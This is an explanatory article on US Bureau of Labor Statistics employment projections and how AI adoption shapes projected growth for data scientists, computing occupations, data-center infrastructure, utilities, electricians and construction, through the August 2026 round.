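# US Bureau of Labor Statistics projections for jobs that AI is expected to create, such as data scientists

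## How BLS projects employment in an occupation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), an agency of the Department of Labor, measures employment, unemployment and wages. Once a year it also projects employment ten years ahead in about 830 occupations. The latest projections, published on August 27, 2026 in the news release *Employment Projections* (2026), cover 2025 to 2035. BLS expects total employment to grow slowly, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million, or 3.5 percent. It expects some occupations to grow several times faster, and for a number of them, such as data scientists, it gives the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) as one of the reasons.

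*Summary Brief National Employment Projections* (2020) dates the first formal numerical BLS projections to 1960, long before the current interest in AI. Students, jobseekers and career counselors use the projections to judge which jobs will be in demand, and can look them up in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, the BLS online career guide. State agencies base their own projections on the national ones, and policymakers use both to decide which training programs to offer and fund.

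Each round of projections is named for its first and last years, as in 2025–35. The first is the base year, for which BLS estimates actual employment. BLS publishes a projection for the last year but not for the years in between.

### From population to occupations

BLS's *Employment Projections Methods Overview* describes six steps, which BLS repeats until the results are consistent. The first is to project the labor force, meaning everyone aged 16 or over who has a job or is looking for one. BLS takes population projections from the Census Bureau, splits the population into groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplies the size of each group by the share it expects to be in the labor force.

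BLS then enters the labor force total into a model of the whole economy, which it licenses from the data company S&P Global Market Intelligence. The model yields gross domestic product (GDP), total employment and the main categories of spending. In the third step, BLS breaks that spending down into particular goods and services.

Final sales understate what industries have to produce, because industries also buy from each other. A car buyer pays for a car, but somebody has to make the steel in it. The fourth step therefore uses input-output tables, which record these purchases. BLS's *Employment Projections*, the 2021 edition of the program's methods handbook, defines the quantities involved, and the standard relation between them is

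$$g = D(I - BD)^{-1}e$$

Here $e$ is final demand for each commodity, $B$ gives the amount of each commodity that an industry uses per dollar of its output, $D$ gives the share of each commodity that each industry makes, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $g$ is the output of each industry. The inverse adds up the whole chain of purchases, such as the steel for a car and the electricity used to make that steel. Spending on a data center can therefore raise projected output in industries that do no business with its owner.

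BLS then converts output into jobs. For each industry, it estimates an equation that relates total hours of work to output, to wages relative to the price of the output, and to a time trend that stands for technological change. It estimates average weekly hours separately and uses them to convert total hours into jobs. Analysts review the implied output per hour and change the employment figure where they think technology will make an industry depart from its past pattern.

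The last step divides each industry's jobs among occupations. BLS does this in the National Employment Matrix, a table of employment by occupation and industry for the base year and the projected year. The percentages of an industry's jobs held by each occupation are called the industry's staffing pattern. BLS gets the base-year staffing patterns from a survey of employers. For the projected year, BLS economists read scholarly articles and news stories, interview experts and study past data, then decide which shares will rise or fall and by how much. The shares in an industry must add up to 100 percent, so if data scientists' share of insurance jobs rises, the share of at least one other occupation in insurance must fall.

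Economists use a good deal of judgment here. The 2021 handbook describes how they combine the expected effects of different trends into one number for the change in an occupation's share, but it gives no formula for turning an expert interview into that number.

### Two ways for an occupation to grow

Employment in an occupation is the number of jobs in each industry multiplied by the occupation's share of those jobs, summed over all industries. An occupation can therefore grow because the industries that employ it grow, or because its share of their jobs rises. Most fast-growing occupations grow for both reasons, in proportions that vary widely between occupations.

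Data scientists use statistics and software to draw conclusions from large sets of data. BLS's *Fastest growing occupations* puts their employment at 275,600 in 2025 and 371,000 in 2035, a gain of 95,400 jobs, or 34.6 percent (about 3 percent a year). Total employment is projected to grow by only 3.5 percent over the decade, so data scientists' share of all jobs would rise by about 30 percent (1.346 divided by 1.035 is 1.30), from roughly 16 in every 10,000 jobs to 21.

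Growing industries alone could not account for much of this growth. The fastest-growing major sector in the 2025–35 round is utilities, at 9.8 percent. If data scientists kept a constant share of the jobs in every sector, their employment could not grow by more than about that. The rest has to come from a larger share of jobs within sectors. Data scientists also work in too many industries for growth in any one of them to explain the increase. According to *Data Scientists*, the occupation's page in BLS's career guide, the largest employer in 2024 was the computer systems design industry, made up of firms that design and manage computer systems for clients, with only 11 percent of data scientists. In its list of reasons for the 2024–34 projections, BLS expects the occupation's share of jobs to rise across all industries because businesses will collect more data.

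BLS projects fast growth for data scientists but relatively few new jobs. The 95,400 it expects are about 1.6 percent of the 5.9 million jobs it expects the economy to add. Home health and personal care aides, whose growth rate is about half as high, account for 847,300, or 14 percent.

Projected openings exceed job growth because employers also need to replace workers who retire or move to other occupations. For 2024–34, BLS projected about 23,400 openings a year for data scientists and growth of about 8,250 jobs a year, so roughly two-thirds of the openings would come from replacing workers.

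The 95,400 also should not be read as the number of jobs AI creates, because the published figures combine every influence on employment. BLS's *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* explains that new technology enters the projections in two places, through the number of workers an industry needs for a given output and through staffing patterns. BLS warns that the figures cannot be used to isolate the effect of a single technology.

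### What BLS assumes about technology

BLS projections describe what would happen to employment under a set of stated assumptions, and BLS insists that they are not forecasts. If the assumptions fail, employment will differ from the projection. BLS prints its projections to the nearest hundred jobs but advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes rather than the exact values. Three assumptions matter most for AI.

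One assumption is full employment, meaning that in the projected year nobody is out of work because the economy is weak. Some unemployment remains, since people take time to move between jobs, but no more than is consistent with stable inflation. BLS does this to keep recessions and booms out of a ten-year comparison. As a result, the projections cannot show AI causing mass unemployment or a general surge in jobs. In the projections, total employment depends on the size of the labor force, and technology can only move jobs from one industry or occupation to another.

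BLS also assumes that technology and productivity will advance at their historical pace. It added this to the general assumptions in its methods handbook after the 2021 edition. BLS needs the assumption because its equations extend past relationships into the future, and those relationships would probably no longer hold if technology advanced much faster than before. In that case, BLS says in the technical note to the August 2026 release, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results." Critics' main objection to the projections is that AI may already have made this assumption untenable.

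The same note gives a reason why faster progress might affect projected employment less than one would think. Suppose AI makes workers in every industry 20 percent more productive than BLS had assumed. Under full employment, the same number of people work and produce 20 percent more. GDP is higher, but each industry needs as many workers as before, so projected employment does not change.

This holds only if demand for every industry's output also rises by the same 20 percent, a condition BLS does not state. People who become richer don't buy 20 percent more of everything. BLS's model of consumer spending, as the 2021 handbook describes it, relates each of 78 product categories to income separately, so even uniform productivity growth could shift some jobs between industries.

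Uneven productivity growth across industries can shift many more jobs. If output per worker rises by 20 percent in one industry alone and demand for its product rises by 10 percent, the industry needs about 8 percent fewer workers. If demand rises by 30 percent, it needs about 8 percent more. BLS agrees that its methods could capture such differences but says it "has no data on which to base these differential productivity impacts". It prefers a scenario with ordinary technological progress to adjustments it would regard as highly speculative.

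Although BLS lacks the data to treat AI systematically across all industries, it has made individual corrections. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025), written by three BLS economists, explains how the agency handled AI in the 2023–33 round. It attributes part of the slow growth projected for legal services, 1.6 percent over the decade, to law firms' use of AI tools for research and document review.

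### When BLS adjusts for a new technology

Under the third assumption, BLS makes those corrections to historical trends only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. The August 2026 BLS factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* places most of the AI-related changes in computing and mathematics, arts and media, business and office work, and law.

Machovec and colleagues illustrate the rule with two older cases. In the early 2000s, digital cameras were about to displace film. The data did not yet show any decline among photographic process workers, who develop and print photographs, but BLS projected that their employment would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014. It fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, and by 2023 only 9,200 were left. BLS was right to project a decline early but was far too cautious, since the actual fall by 2014 was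 nearly three times the projected one.

By contrast, BLS made no adjustment for truck drivers, although many people in the 2010s expected self-driving vehicles to replace them. BLS judged that regulation and concerns about public safety would hold the technology back. Employment of heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

Machovec and colleagues attribute the difference to how clear the path to adoption was. Digital cameras improved on a product that people already used, and they were already replacing film. The economists group generative AI, which produces text, images or code, with self-driving vehicles because they consider the timing and scale of many of its effects too uncertain to include in the projections. That was their assessment as of June 2024, and in August 2026 BLS still described the uncertainty as very high.

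Two cases that BLS picked from its own history are weak evidence for a general rule, and both concern jobs that a technology might destroy. Michael Handel ran a wider test in a 2022 article in the *Monthly Labor Review*, the BLS journal. BLS refers readers to this article for the historical record. Handel took 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk, and compared the BLS projections for 2008–18 with what happened.

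| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations at risk | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All occupations in the economy | +10.1% | +6.6% |

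As a group, the occupations supposedly in danger grew slightly faster than overall employment, and BLS's projection of their combined growth was off by less than a percentage point. Its projections for individual occupations were often badly wrong, but the errors largely canceled out. The steepest declines had causes other than AI. BLS research attributed the loss of programming jobs mostly to offshoring, and the loss of telemarketing jobs to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

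One widely cited estimate held that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation between 2010 and 2030. Handel found that the occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018 shed 4.4 million jobs in total, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999. Handel concluded that technology had changed employment gradually and that neither the data nor the projections showed a break from that pattern. This supports the historical-pace assumption for the period studied, but Handel's employment figures end in 2019, before generative AI came into general use.

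The article also has some evidence on the jobs that new technology creates. BLS projected that computing occupations would grow by 22.3 percent from 2008 to 2018, and they grew by 31.1 percent. It projected 13.1 percent growth for statisticians, probably the occupation closest to data scientists at the time, and their number nearly doubled, from 22,600 to 44,400. Computer and information research scientists grew by only 9.7 percent, compared with a projected 24.2 percent.

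## Computing jobs in the rounds up to 2024–34

BLS was projecting very fast growth for data scientists and information security analysts, who protect computer networks, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced many people to generative AI, on November 30, 2022. Three years earlier, in the 2018–28 round, BLS projected growth of 31.6 percent for security analysts. Its figures for these analysts in later rounds are close to that.

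| Round | Data scientists | Information security analysts | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–28 | no category | 31.6% | 5.2% |
| 2019–29 | 30.9% (with a residual group) | 31.2% | 3.7% |
| 2021–31 | 35.8% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| 2023–33 | 36.0% | 32.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024–34 | 33.5% | 28.5% | 3.1% |

The federal government added data scientists to its standard list of occupations in 2018, and BLS at first counted them together with a residual group of mathematical workers. BLS projected 30.9 percent growth for this joint category in *Projected percent change, by selected computer and mathematical occupations, 2019–29*. In the 2021–31 round, published in September 2022, BLS listed data scientists as a separate occupation. The joint figure is probably a fair guide to data scientists alone, because the residual group had only 4,600 jobs in 2023, when BLS counted 202,900 data scientists.

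Some of the movement in the table arises because BLS expected total employment to grow faster in some rounds than in others. Dividing by growth in total employment removes this effect and gives the projected rise in each occupation's share of all jobs. That rise does not jump for either occupation after ChatGPT's release. For security analysts it is between 25 and 28 percent in all five rounds. For data scientists it is 26 percent in 2019–29, 29 percent in 2021–31, 31 percent in 2023–33 and 29 percent in 2024–34.

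The projected number of new data science jobs doubled, from 40,500 in the 2021–31 round to 82,500 in the 2024–34 round. The whole increase comes from a larger starting point, which rose from about 113,000 data scientists in 2021 to 245,900 in 2024, since the projected growth rate fell slightly between those rounds.

The 2021–31 rates partly reflect recovery from the pandemic recession, because employment was still low in 2021. This affects computing less than restaurants or cinemas. BLS projected 15.4 percent growth for computer and mathematical occupations as a group, and they had grown by 4.6 percent by August 2022. BLS attributed the remaining growth to long-term demand.

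### How AI entered the reasoning

For the 2018–28 round, BLS attributed the growth of computing jobs to cyberattacks, the spread of internet-connected devices and the growing amount of data online. AI was not among these reasons, and it had only a minor role a year later. Zilberman and Ice (2021), in *Why computer occupations are behind strong STEM employment growth*, listed AI, robotics and machine learning among the technologies that would change workplaces, but put much more weight on connected devices, such as smart thermostats, and on data breaches, which reached a record 7,098 in 2019. They also cited an implausible forecast that the number of connected devices would grow from 7 billion in 2018 to 31 billion by the end of 2020.

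BLS announced the 2021–31 round less than three months before ChatGPT came out. In its news release, BLS attributed growth in computing and mathematical jobs to cloud computing, cybersecurity, connected devices and data, again without naming AI. In a longer article in November 2022, BLS listed AI among several technologies that computer workers would develop. It also cited AI-based virtual assistants as a reason for expecting fewer customer service representatives, so it was already using AI to explain job losses as well as gains.

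The February 2025 case studies by Machovec and colleagues cover software developers, whose employment BLS projected to grow 17.9 percent, or by 303,700 jobs, from 2023 to 2033. The economists accept that AI is well suited to much of a developer's work, including writing, testing and documenting code, but they explain why employment could still grow. If developers produce more, software may become cheaper and customers may buy more of it. Companies will also need developers to build and maintain AI-based products.

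The first reason depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI lets each developer produce 20 percent more, and the price of software falls in proportion, by a sixth. Firms would then have to sell 20 percent more software to keep the same number of developers, and 41 percent more to increase that number by 17.9 percent (1.2 × 1.179 = 1.41). Some of that increase in sales could come from the second reason, new demand for AI systems, but Machovec and colleagues do not estimate how much either reason would contribute.

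BLS calls the effect of AI on developers highly uncertain and says there is "no clear evidence" that productivity gains will outweigh demand. That was a fair reading in mid-2024, but BLS also offers no measurement showing that demand will outweigh productivity gains. Because BLS departs from past trends only on convincing evidence, it kept the trend for software developers, which was fast growth. The projected 17.9 percent growth is therefore weak evidence that AI creates jobs for developers, since it mostly reflects that BLS had not found enough reason to expect the opposite.

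The economists reason in the same way about database administrators, who run databases, and database architects, who design them. BLS projected that employment would grow 8.2 percent for administrators and 10.8 percent for architects over 2023–33, or about 6,600 jobs in each occupation. AI can already do many of the administrators' tasks, and in a survey by the database software company Redgate, more than half of respondents were using AI for database management or considering it. But researchers and economists repeatedly told BLS staff that poor data infrastructure was the greatest obstacle to using AI, so companies that want AI would have to hire people to fix their databases first. BLS judged that this demand would outweigh the gains in productivity.

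BLS held that judgment about administrators for one round. In explaining its 2024–34 projections, BLS says it expects their share of jobs to fall as software automates their tasks and employers merge the remaining work into other roles. A chart in *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a poster by the BLS staff who make the projections, shows administrators below the 3.1 percent average growth for all occupations in 2024–34, while database architects remain well above it.

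According to the poster, BLS staff used published scores of AI exposure, which measure how far AI could do or assist an occupation's tasks, to narrow down the occupations to study. They then considered how AI might affect productivity and demand in each, and adjusted the projections conservatively. In computing, they expected occupations that center on design to grow faster than those that center on production. This fits the split between database architects and administrators, and between software developers and computer programmers. Programmers mainly write code to other people's designs, and BLS expected their employment to fall by 9.6 percent from 2023 to 2033. The poster adds that AI-assisted code may be less secure, which would create work for software testers and security analysts.

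*Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026), by the BLS economists Rieley and Colato, gives AI a larger role. They expect firms in many industries to build AI into their operations and to need people trained in computer science, software development and data analysis. They use this to explain the projected growth in jobs for data scientists, software developers (15.8 percent, or 267,700 jobs) and computer and information research scientists, who invent new computing methods (19.7 percent). Wider use of AI also generates more data, which they say data scientists will be needed to analyze. Rieley and Colato attribute the growth in security analyst jobs to the rising number, sophistication and cost of cyberattacks, and mention that the number of compromised healthcare records reached a new high in 2024.

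BLS lowered its projections for all of these occupations in the same round. Between the 2023–33 and 2024–34 projections, projected growth fell from 25.6 to 19.7 percent for research scientists, from 32.7 to 28.5 percent for security analysts, and from 11.7 to 8.6 percent for computer occupations as a group. Other changes in the BLS analysis therefore more than offset any demand that AI added. Slower growth in total employment accounts for only about one percentage point of each decline, and Rieley and Colato do not explain the rest.

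### How far each projection rests on AI

BLS also publishes a table of factors, which gives a short reason for many of the changes it makes to occupations' shares of jobs. The table is closer to the calculation than the articles are, because each entry applies to a particular occupation and industry. But it covers only changes in staffing patterns, not growth from an expanding industry.

The table below lists these reasons with the growth rates from one round before ChatGPT and one after it. In the 2019–29 round, BLS combined software developers with testers, and database administrators with architects, so the 2023–33 rates combine them too.

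| Occupation | 2019–29 | 2023–33 | Reason given by BLS for 2024–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | +31.2% | +32.7% | More cyberattacks, offset slightly by automation and AI |
| Data scientists | +30.9% | +36.0% | More data to analyze |
| Software developers and testers | +21.5% | +17.3% | For developers: more connected devices; AI only in the research industry |
| Computer and information research scientists | +15.4% | +25.6% | Demand for new technologies, including AI |
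| Database administrators and architects | +9.7% | +9.3% | For administrators: automation lowers their share |
| Computer systems analysts | +7.4% | +10.7% | Networks to support investments such as AI |
| Computer network architects | +5.0% | +13.4% | Networks to support investments such as AI |
| Computer programmers | −9.4% | −9.6% | Automation lowers their share |

The projection for data scientists depends little on the recent spread of AI. BLS had already projected growth of more than 30 percent for 2019–29, before that spread, and its table of factors for 2024–34 still lists only the growing volume of data. BLS gives the same explanation on the occupation's page in its career guide. But AI is hard to separate from the work itself. BLS lists building models for machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, among data scientists' tasks, so the older projections probably included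 some demand for AI under the heading of data analysis.

The reasons in the table of factors explain the direction of a change better than its size. BLS describes growing amounts of data in almost the same words for data scientists, statisticians, and operations research analysts, who use mathematics to improve how organizations run. Yet for 2024–34 it projected growth of 33.5 percent for data scientists and 21.5 percent for operations research analysts. For 2023–33 it projected 11.8 percent for statisticians, about a third of the rate for data scientists. Something besides the volume of data must explain these gaps, but BLS does not identify it in its published reasons.

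In the table of factors, AI has a small negative effect on balance for security analysts, because automated tools let each analyst do more. Insecure code, which the poster discusses, would have the opposite effect, but the table does not include it. Cyberattacks are the main reason for the projected growth, as they were in 2018–28. Attackers can also use AI, which could become a reason for faster growth, but BLS does not cite it for 2024–34.

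AI probably matters most for computer network architects, who design communication networks, and computer systems analysts, who study an organization's computer systems and plan improvements. BLS names AI as a reason for growth in both jobs, and both have higher projected growth rates in 2023–33 than in 2019–29. The rate for network architects nearly tripled. Research scientists fit the same pattern. But BLS lists AI as one item in a broader category, which is "high-tech investments" for architects and analysts. The pandemic also came between the two rounds, and remote work requires networks, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI.

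AI's role in the projected demand for software developers is less clear. Rieley and Colato name AI as a source of that demand, but the table of factors lists it only for the research and development industry, which includes AI laboratories. For all other industries, the table lists connected devices, which Zilberman and Ice also wrote about in 2021. The projected growth rate has since fallen.

BLS makes one of its clearest attributions to AI for a job outside computing, training and development specialists. It expects their share of employment to rise because advances such as AI and large language models will require continuous training. It projected that their employment would grow 10.8 percent in 2024–34, adding 48,700 jobs, more than half as many as data scientists would gain.

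BLS projected that the computer systems design industry would add 386,800 jobs from 2024 to 2034, many more than any of these occupations. This is an increase of 15.8 percent and almost half of the growth projected for professional, scientific and technical services. Rieley and Colato attribute it mainly to continued investment in information technology and demand for custom software. They list AI-based systems among the products in demand, alongside cybersecurity and cloud computing. They also describe a growing market for advice on how to adopt AI, but under management and technical consulting, a separate industry projected to grow 9.4 percent.

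BLS's projection for computer systems design and related services was also higher before it took AI into account. *Projected percent change in employment, by selected computer-related industries, 2019–29* shows the industry growing by 26.1 percent, or by 31.8 percent in a scenario with strong lasting effects from the pandemic. The main projection implied 2,776,700 jobs in 2029, according to BLS's *Computer systems design and related services, projected employment levels in target year*. In the 2024–34 round, BLS expected 2,831,600 jobs in 2034, only 2 percent more than the earlier projection for 2029.

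## The August 2026 round: data centers, electricity and slower growth in computing jobs

Between August 2025 and August 2026, BLS raised its ten-year projection for total employment growth from 3.1 to 3.5 percent but cut its projection for computer and mathematical occupations from 10.1 to 7.3 percent. In the 2025–35 round, which BLS published alongside a new classification of occupations by AI exposure, these occupations fell from second to fifth among the 22 major groups ranked by projected growth rate. BLS now projects that utilities will be the fastest-growing major sector, largely because it expects data centers to need so much electricity.

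| Occupation or industry | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Data scientists | +33.5% | +34.6% |
| Computer and information research scientists | +19.7% | +21.8% |
| Information security analysts | +28.5% | +21.0% |
| Software developers | +15.8% | +10.2% |
| Solar photovoltaic installers | +42.1% | +36.5% |
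| Wind turbine service technicians | +49.9% | +29.5% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | +7.5% | +8.6% |
| Utilities | +4.9% | +9.8% |
| Computing infrastructure industry | +20.3% | +25.1% |
| Other electrical equipment manufacturing | +29.2% | +25.9% |

### Computing jobs

Growth rates are a poor guide to how BLS revised its projections for the smaller computing occupations, because the starting employment levels also changed. In the new round, BLS starts with 12 percent more data scientists than in the previous one and projects almost the same growth rate. The projected level for 2035 is therefore 13 percent above the level BLS had projected for 2034, which is a large upward revision.

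The higher growth rate for computer and information research scientists comes from a lower base. Their estimated number fell from 40,300 to 38,600, and BLS now expects 47,000 in 2035, fewer than the 48,300 it had expected for 2034.

The number of security analysts rose from 182,800 to 192,900, while the projected level hardly changed: 234,900 for 2034 in the old round and 233,400 for 2035 in the new one. If BLS had extended its old growth path by a year, it would have projected about 241,000 analysts in 2035, or 25 percent more than in 2025. So roughly half of the drop in projected growth from 28.5 to 21.0 percent comes from growth that has already happened, and the other half comes from a lower expectation for 2035. Even so, the new figure implies that security analysts' share of all jobs will rise by only 17 percent, compared with 25 to 28 percent in five earlier rounds.

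Software developers account for most of the slowdown in computing occupations. BLS counted about 1.7 million of them in 2024, so cutting their growth by 5.6 percentage points removes about 95,000 projected jobs. The cut for the whole group, 2.8 points on 5.4 million jobs, removes about 150,000. Developers ranked 24th among 832 occupations by growth rate in the 2024–34 round but are no longer among the 30 fastest growing. Computer and information systems managers, who direct an organization's computing work, are still on that list, with projected growth of 15.8 percent, or 108,100 jobs. BLS classifies them under management, so the figure for computing occupations doesn't include them.

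Actuaries and operations research analysts also dropped off the list. In the previous round, BLS projected growth of more than 21 percent for both. The slowest-growing occupation on the new list has projected growth of 13.3 percent, so both projections must have fallen by at least eight percentage points. The projection for data scientists rose slightly, although BLS had given the same reason for growth in all three occupations.

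In its release, BLS gives no reason for the cuts. It attributes the remaining growth to the spread of digital tools and AI, and does not mention software developers or security analysts. In the 2025 release, BLS listed software development and data processing among the services that would create demand for workers. The new list has only AI-based systems, research and development, and related consulting. BLS has left the details to a *Monthly Labor Review* article by Machovec and Rieley, which BLS's *Projections Overviews* lists as forthcoming in fall 2026. The corresponding article for the previous round appeared about five months after the release.

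AI tools that let each developer do more are an obvious possible explanation for the slower growth in computing jobs. Some evidence for this is that BLS raised its projection for professional, scientific and technical services from 812,500 new jobs to 926,700. In the previous round, BLS projected that computer systems design, an industry in this sector, would supply almost half of the sector's growth. If the sector is growing faster while computing occupations grow more slowly, BLS may have lowered computing workers' share of the sector's jobs. But BLS gives no separate figure for computer systems design in the new release. Growth could have shifted from that industry toward research and consulting, which would slow the growth in computing jobs without any automation. BLS now projects 7.5 percent growth in life, physical and social science occupations, up from 5.0 percent, and gives AI research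 as one reason.

BLS also did not lower its projections for every group of jobs that AI might automate. It expects office and administrative support jobs to decline by 4.0 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in the previous round, and the projected decline in sales jobs shrank from 2.0 to 1.4 percent. It names AI as a reason for both declines. If BLS cut its projection for developers because it became more pessimistic about AI, it applied that view selectively.

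### From AI to electricity to jobs

A chain of purchases, like those in BLS's input-output tables, links AI to jobs at power companies. Companies that adopt AI buy more computing from data centers, which buy more electricity, and utilities then need more power plants and lines and people to run them. In a March 2025 article on construction, BLS cited one estimate that data centers would use up to 9 percent of US electricity by 2030, compared with 4 percent at the time, and another that put the figure as high as 12 percent.

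Most of the new jobs are at the start of the chain, in computing infrastructure. BLS expects this industry to grow from about 480,000 jobs to 600,000, and attributes the growth to faster adoption of AI. The increase of 120,400 jobs is larger than the 97,900 projected in the previous round. The industry includes web hosting and data processing firms as well as data center operators, so not all of the new jobs will be in data centers.

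Utilities are a small sector, so the projected growth of 9.8 percent amounts to only 58,800 jobs, up from 28,700 in the previous round. Together, utilities and computing infrastructure would add 179,200 jobs, or 3 percent of all the jobs BLS expects the economy to gain. By comparison, a single healthcare industry, services for the elderly and people with disabilities, would add 625,400.

BLS doubled its projection for job growth in utilities, and the whole increase comes from power lines, older kinds of power plant and other utilities outside renewable energy. In the 2024–34 round, BLS expected solar, wind, geothermal and other small-scale kinds of power generation to add 41,600 jobs and the rest of the sector to lose about 12,900. In the new round, it expects the same industries to add 35,800 jobs and the rest of the sector to add about 23,000. BLS expects nearly all of the sector's growth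 to be in electric power rather than gas or water, but in its release it does not divide the jobs between power plants and the grid.

BLS has projected slower job growth in renewable generation in each of the last two rounds. It projected that employment in solar generation would rise by 276 percent in 2023–33 and 180 percent in 2024–34. *These industries will lead hiring in the next decade* (Ma, 2026) gives a figure of 153 percent for 2025–35. The figures for wind over the same three periods are 115, 81 and 62 percent.

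The same is true of the people who install and maintain the equipment, although BLS now explains their growth by rising demand for electricity, which it attributes largely to AI. For solar installers, the growth rate fell from 48.0 percent in 2023–33 to 42.1 and then 36.5 percent, mostly because the base grew from 25,000 installers to 31,100. BLS projected about 12,000 new jobs in each of the two earlier rounds and projects 11,300 now. For wind technicians, BLS lowered its projection of total employment from 20,500 in 2034 to 15,300 in 2035, and the gain over the decade fell from 6,800 jobs to 3,500. BLS gives no reason, but a change in energy policy is one possible explanation, because its projections assume current law and it names tax incentives among the policies that can affect demand for an occupation.

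The industry that BLS calls "other electrical equipment and component manufacturing" makes fiber optic cable, as well as batteries for energy storage and electric vehicles. In the new round, BLS cites demand for cable to carry data across AI infrastructure as a reason for growth. The industry's projected growth rate still fell by about three percentage points, and much of its growth depends on batteries, regardless of what happens to AI.

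### Electricians, engineers and construction

Workers are also needed to build the data centers and connect them to the grid. BLS names AI as one of several causes of growth in some of these occupations and does not name it as a cause in others.

| Occupation or sector | Earlier round | Later round | Reasons BLS gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | +10.8% (2023–33) | +9.2% (2025–35) | Connecting solar and wind power; grid upgrades, partly for AI |
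| Power-line installers | +7.6% (2023–33) | +6.6% (2024–34) | Housing, business complexes, electric vehicles, a more complex grid |
| Electrical engineers | +7.1% (2024–34) | +9.9% (2025–35) | Consumer electronics, solar arrays, semiconductors, communications |
| Construction | +4.7% (2023–33) | +4.4% (2024–34) | For 2023–33: population growth, power generation, data centers, electric vehicles |

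BLS makes the clearest connection to AI for electricians, whose number it expects to rise from 821,000 to 896,900. *Electricians*, the occupation's page in BLS's career guide, describes an indirect connection. AI and data centers raise demand for electricity, so the grid needs upgrades and new lines, and electricians connect the new equipment. (Since a revision on November 30, 2026, the page has called AI "Super Intelligence or SI".) For the 2023–33 round, BLS cited more direct work, wiring new data centers and installing chargers for electric vehicles. It no longer cites the chargers.

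BLS added AI to its reasons for expecting growth in electrician jobs, but the growth rate it projects is lower than two rounds earlier. As with solar installers, the projection now starts from a higher number of jobs. BLS estimates that the number of electricians grew by 41,200 from 2023 to 2025, almost half of the 84,300 it had projected for the decade to 2033.

BLS's reasons for expecting demand for power-line installers changed between rounds. In its article on 2023–33, BLS expected them to find work at data centers, at charging stations and on lines from new wind and solar plants. *Electrical Power-Line Installers and Repairers*, the BLS page that covers 2024–34, does not mention AI or data centers. It lists new housing and business complexes as the first source of demand, followed by electric vehicles and the growing complexity of the grid. BLS projected 8,400 more jobs by 2034, on top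 of 127,400 in 2024. Some of the lines will certainly serve data centers, but the projection would probably be much the same without them.

Electrical engineers are the only group in the table with faster projected growth in the later round. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, a Labor Department page based on BLS data, shows their number rising from 192,000 to 205,700 in the 2024–34 round. A year later, BLS's *Electrical and Electronics Engineers* projected an increase from 199,700 to 219,500. It names semiconductors, which include the chips that AI runs on, as a reason for growth, but does not name AI itself. The revision for utilities must have contributed a little. A tenth of electrical engineers work in electric power, so if projected growth there rose by about five percentage points, as it did for utilities overall, that would add half a point to the occupation's growth and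 leave about two points from other sources.

BLS had already raised its projection for construction as a whole before the 2025–35 round. Its projected growth for 2023–33, about 0.5 percent a year, was more than three times the previous round's rate, as an industry economist pointed out in ENR's *Labor Dept. Projects 10-Year Gain for Construction Employment* (2024). In the 2024–34 round, BLS lowered its projection of new construction jobs slightly, from 380,100 to 360,500. For 2025–35, it projects 6 percent growth for construction trades workers, the group that includes electricians.

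BLS attributes most of the long-run growth in construction to a growing population and economy, which need homes, schools, shops and factories. It cites power generation, data centers and electric vehicles as reasons some parts of the sector will grow faster than others. It does not estimate how many jobs each will create, and the industry figures do not separate them. For example, BLS projected that electrical contractors would add 70,500 jobs in 2023–33, but the same firms wire houses, chargers and data centers. It projected another 52,200 jobs at firms that put up nonresidential buildings, which include offices and factories as well as data centers.

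### Why a building boom may not show

The lack of projections for the years before 2035 matters more for construction than for the other jobs in the chain, because a data center needs builders only until it is finished but needs operators and electricity for as long as it runs. Data centers would employ as many builders in 2035 as in 2026 only if companies were still building them at the same rate, or at a higher rate if productivity rises. If the boom ends in 2031, even an accurate projection for 2035 would omit the builders employed during the boom.

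In BLS's own data, for example, construction employment was 6.5 million in 1999 and 6.0 million in 2009. A comparison of only those two years shows a loss of half a million jobs, but it misses the 1.1 million jobs that the housing boom had added by 2006 and that the crash then wiped out.

A boom already under way in the base year can make projected growth look slower. There were about 8.2 million construction jobs in 2024. Suppose 100,000 of them existed only because of a temporary surge in building, and BLS was right about the number of jobs in 2034. Growth from 2024 to 2034 would be 4.4 percent, as BLS projected, but it would be 5.7 percent if the temporary jobs were left out of the 2024 count.

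Recent estimates suggest that the surge is much larger. Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs calculate that construction jobs exposed to data centers are 319,000 above the level implied by broader construction trends since 2022 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Their June 2026 estimate was 212,000.

For comparison, BLS projected 380,100 new jobs in the whole construction sector from 2023 to 2033. About 234,000 of them were in the industries that do most of the work on data centers: nonresidential builders and the contractors who install wiring, plumbing and heating, other building equipment, power lines and concrete. That figure includes jobs on homes, offices and other projects. By Goldman's estimate, data centers alone have had a larger effect in about four years than BLS expected from all causes in ten.

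The two figures measure different things, so this does not prove BLS wrong. Goldman's estimate depends on what trend one assumes construction would otherwise have followed, and is not a count of workers. A weak housing market could also make data center work stand out more. The estimate describes 2026, when the boom was still under way. Lichtenberg reports that in November nonresidential specialty contractors added 8,800 jobs while total US payrolls fell by 6,000. BLS's figure for 2033 could still be right if most of the extra jobs disappear by then.

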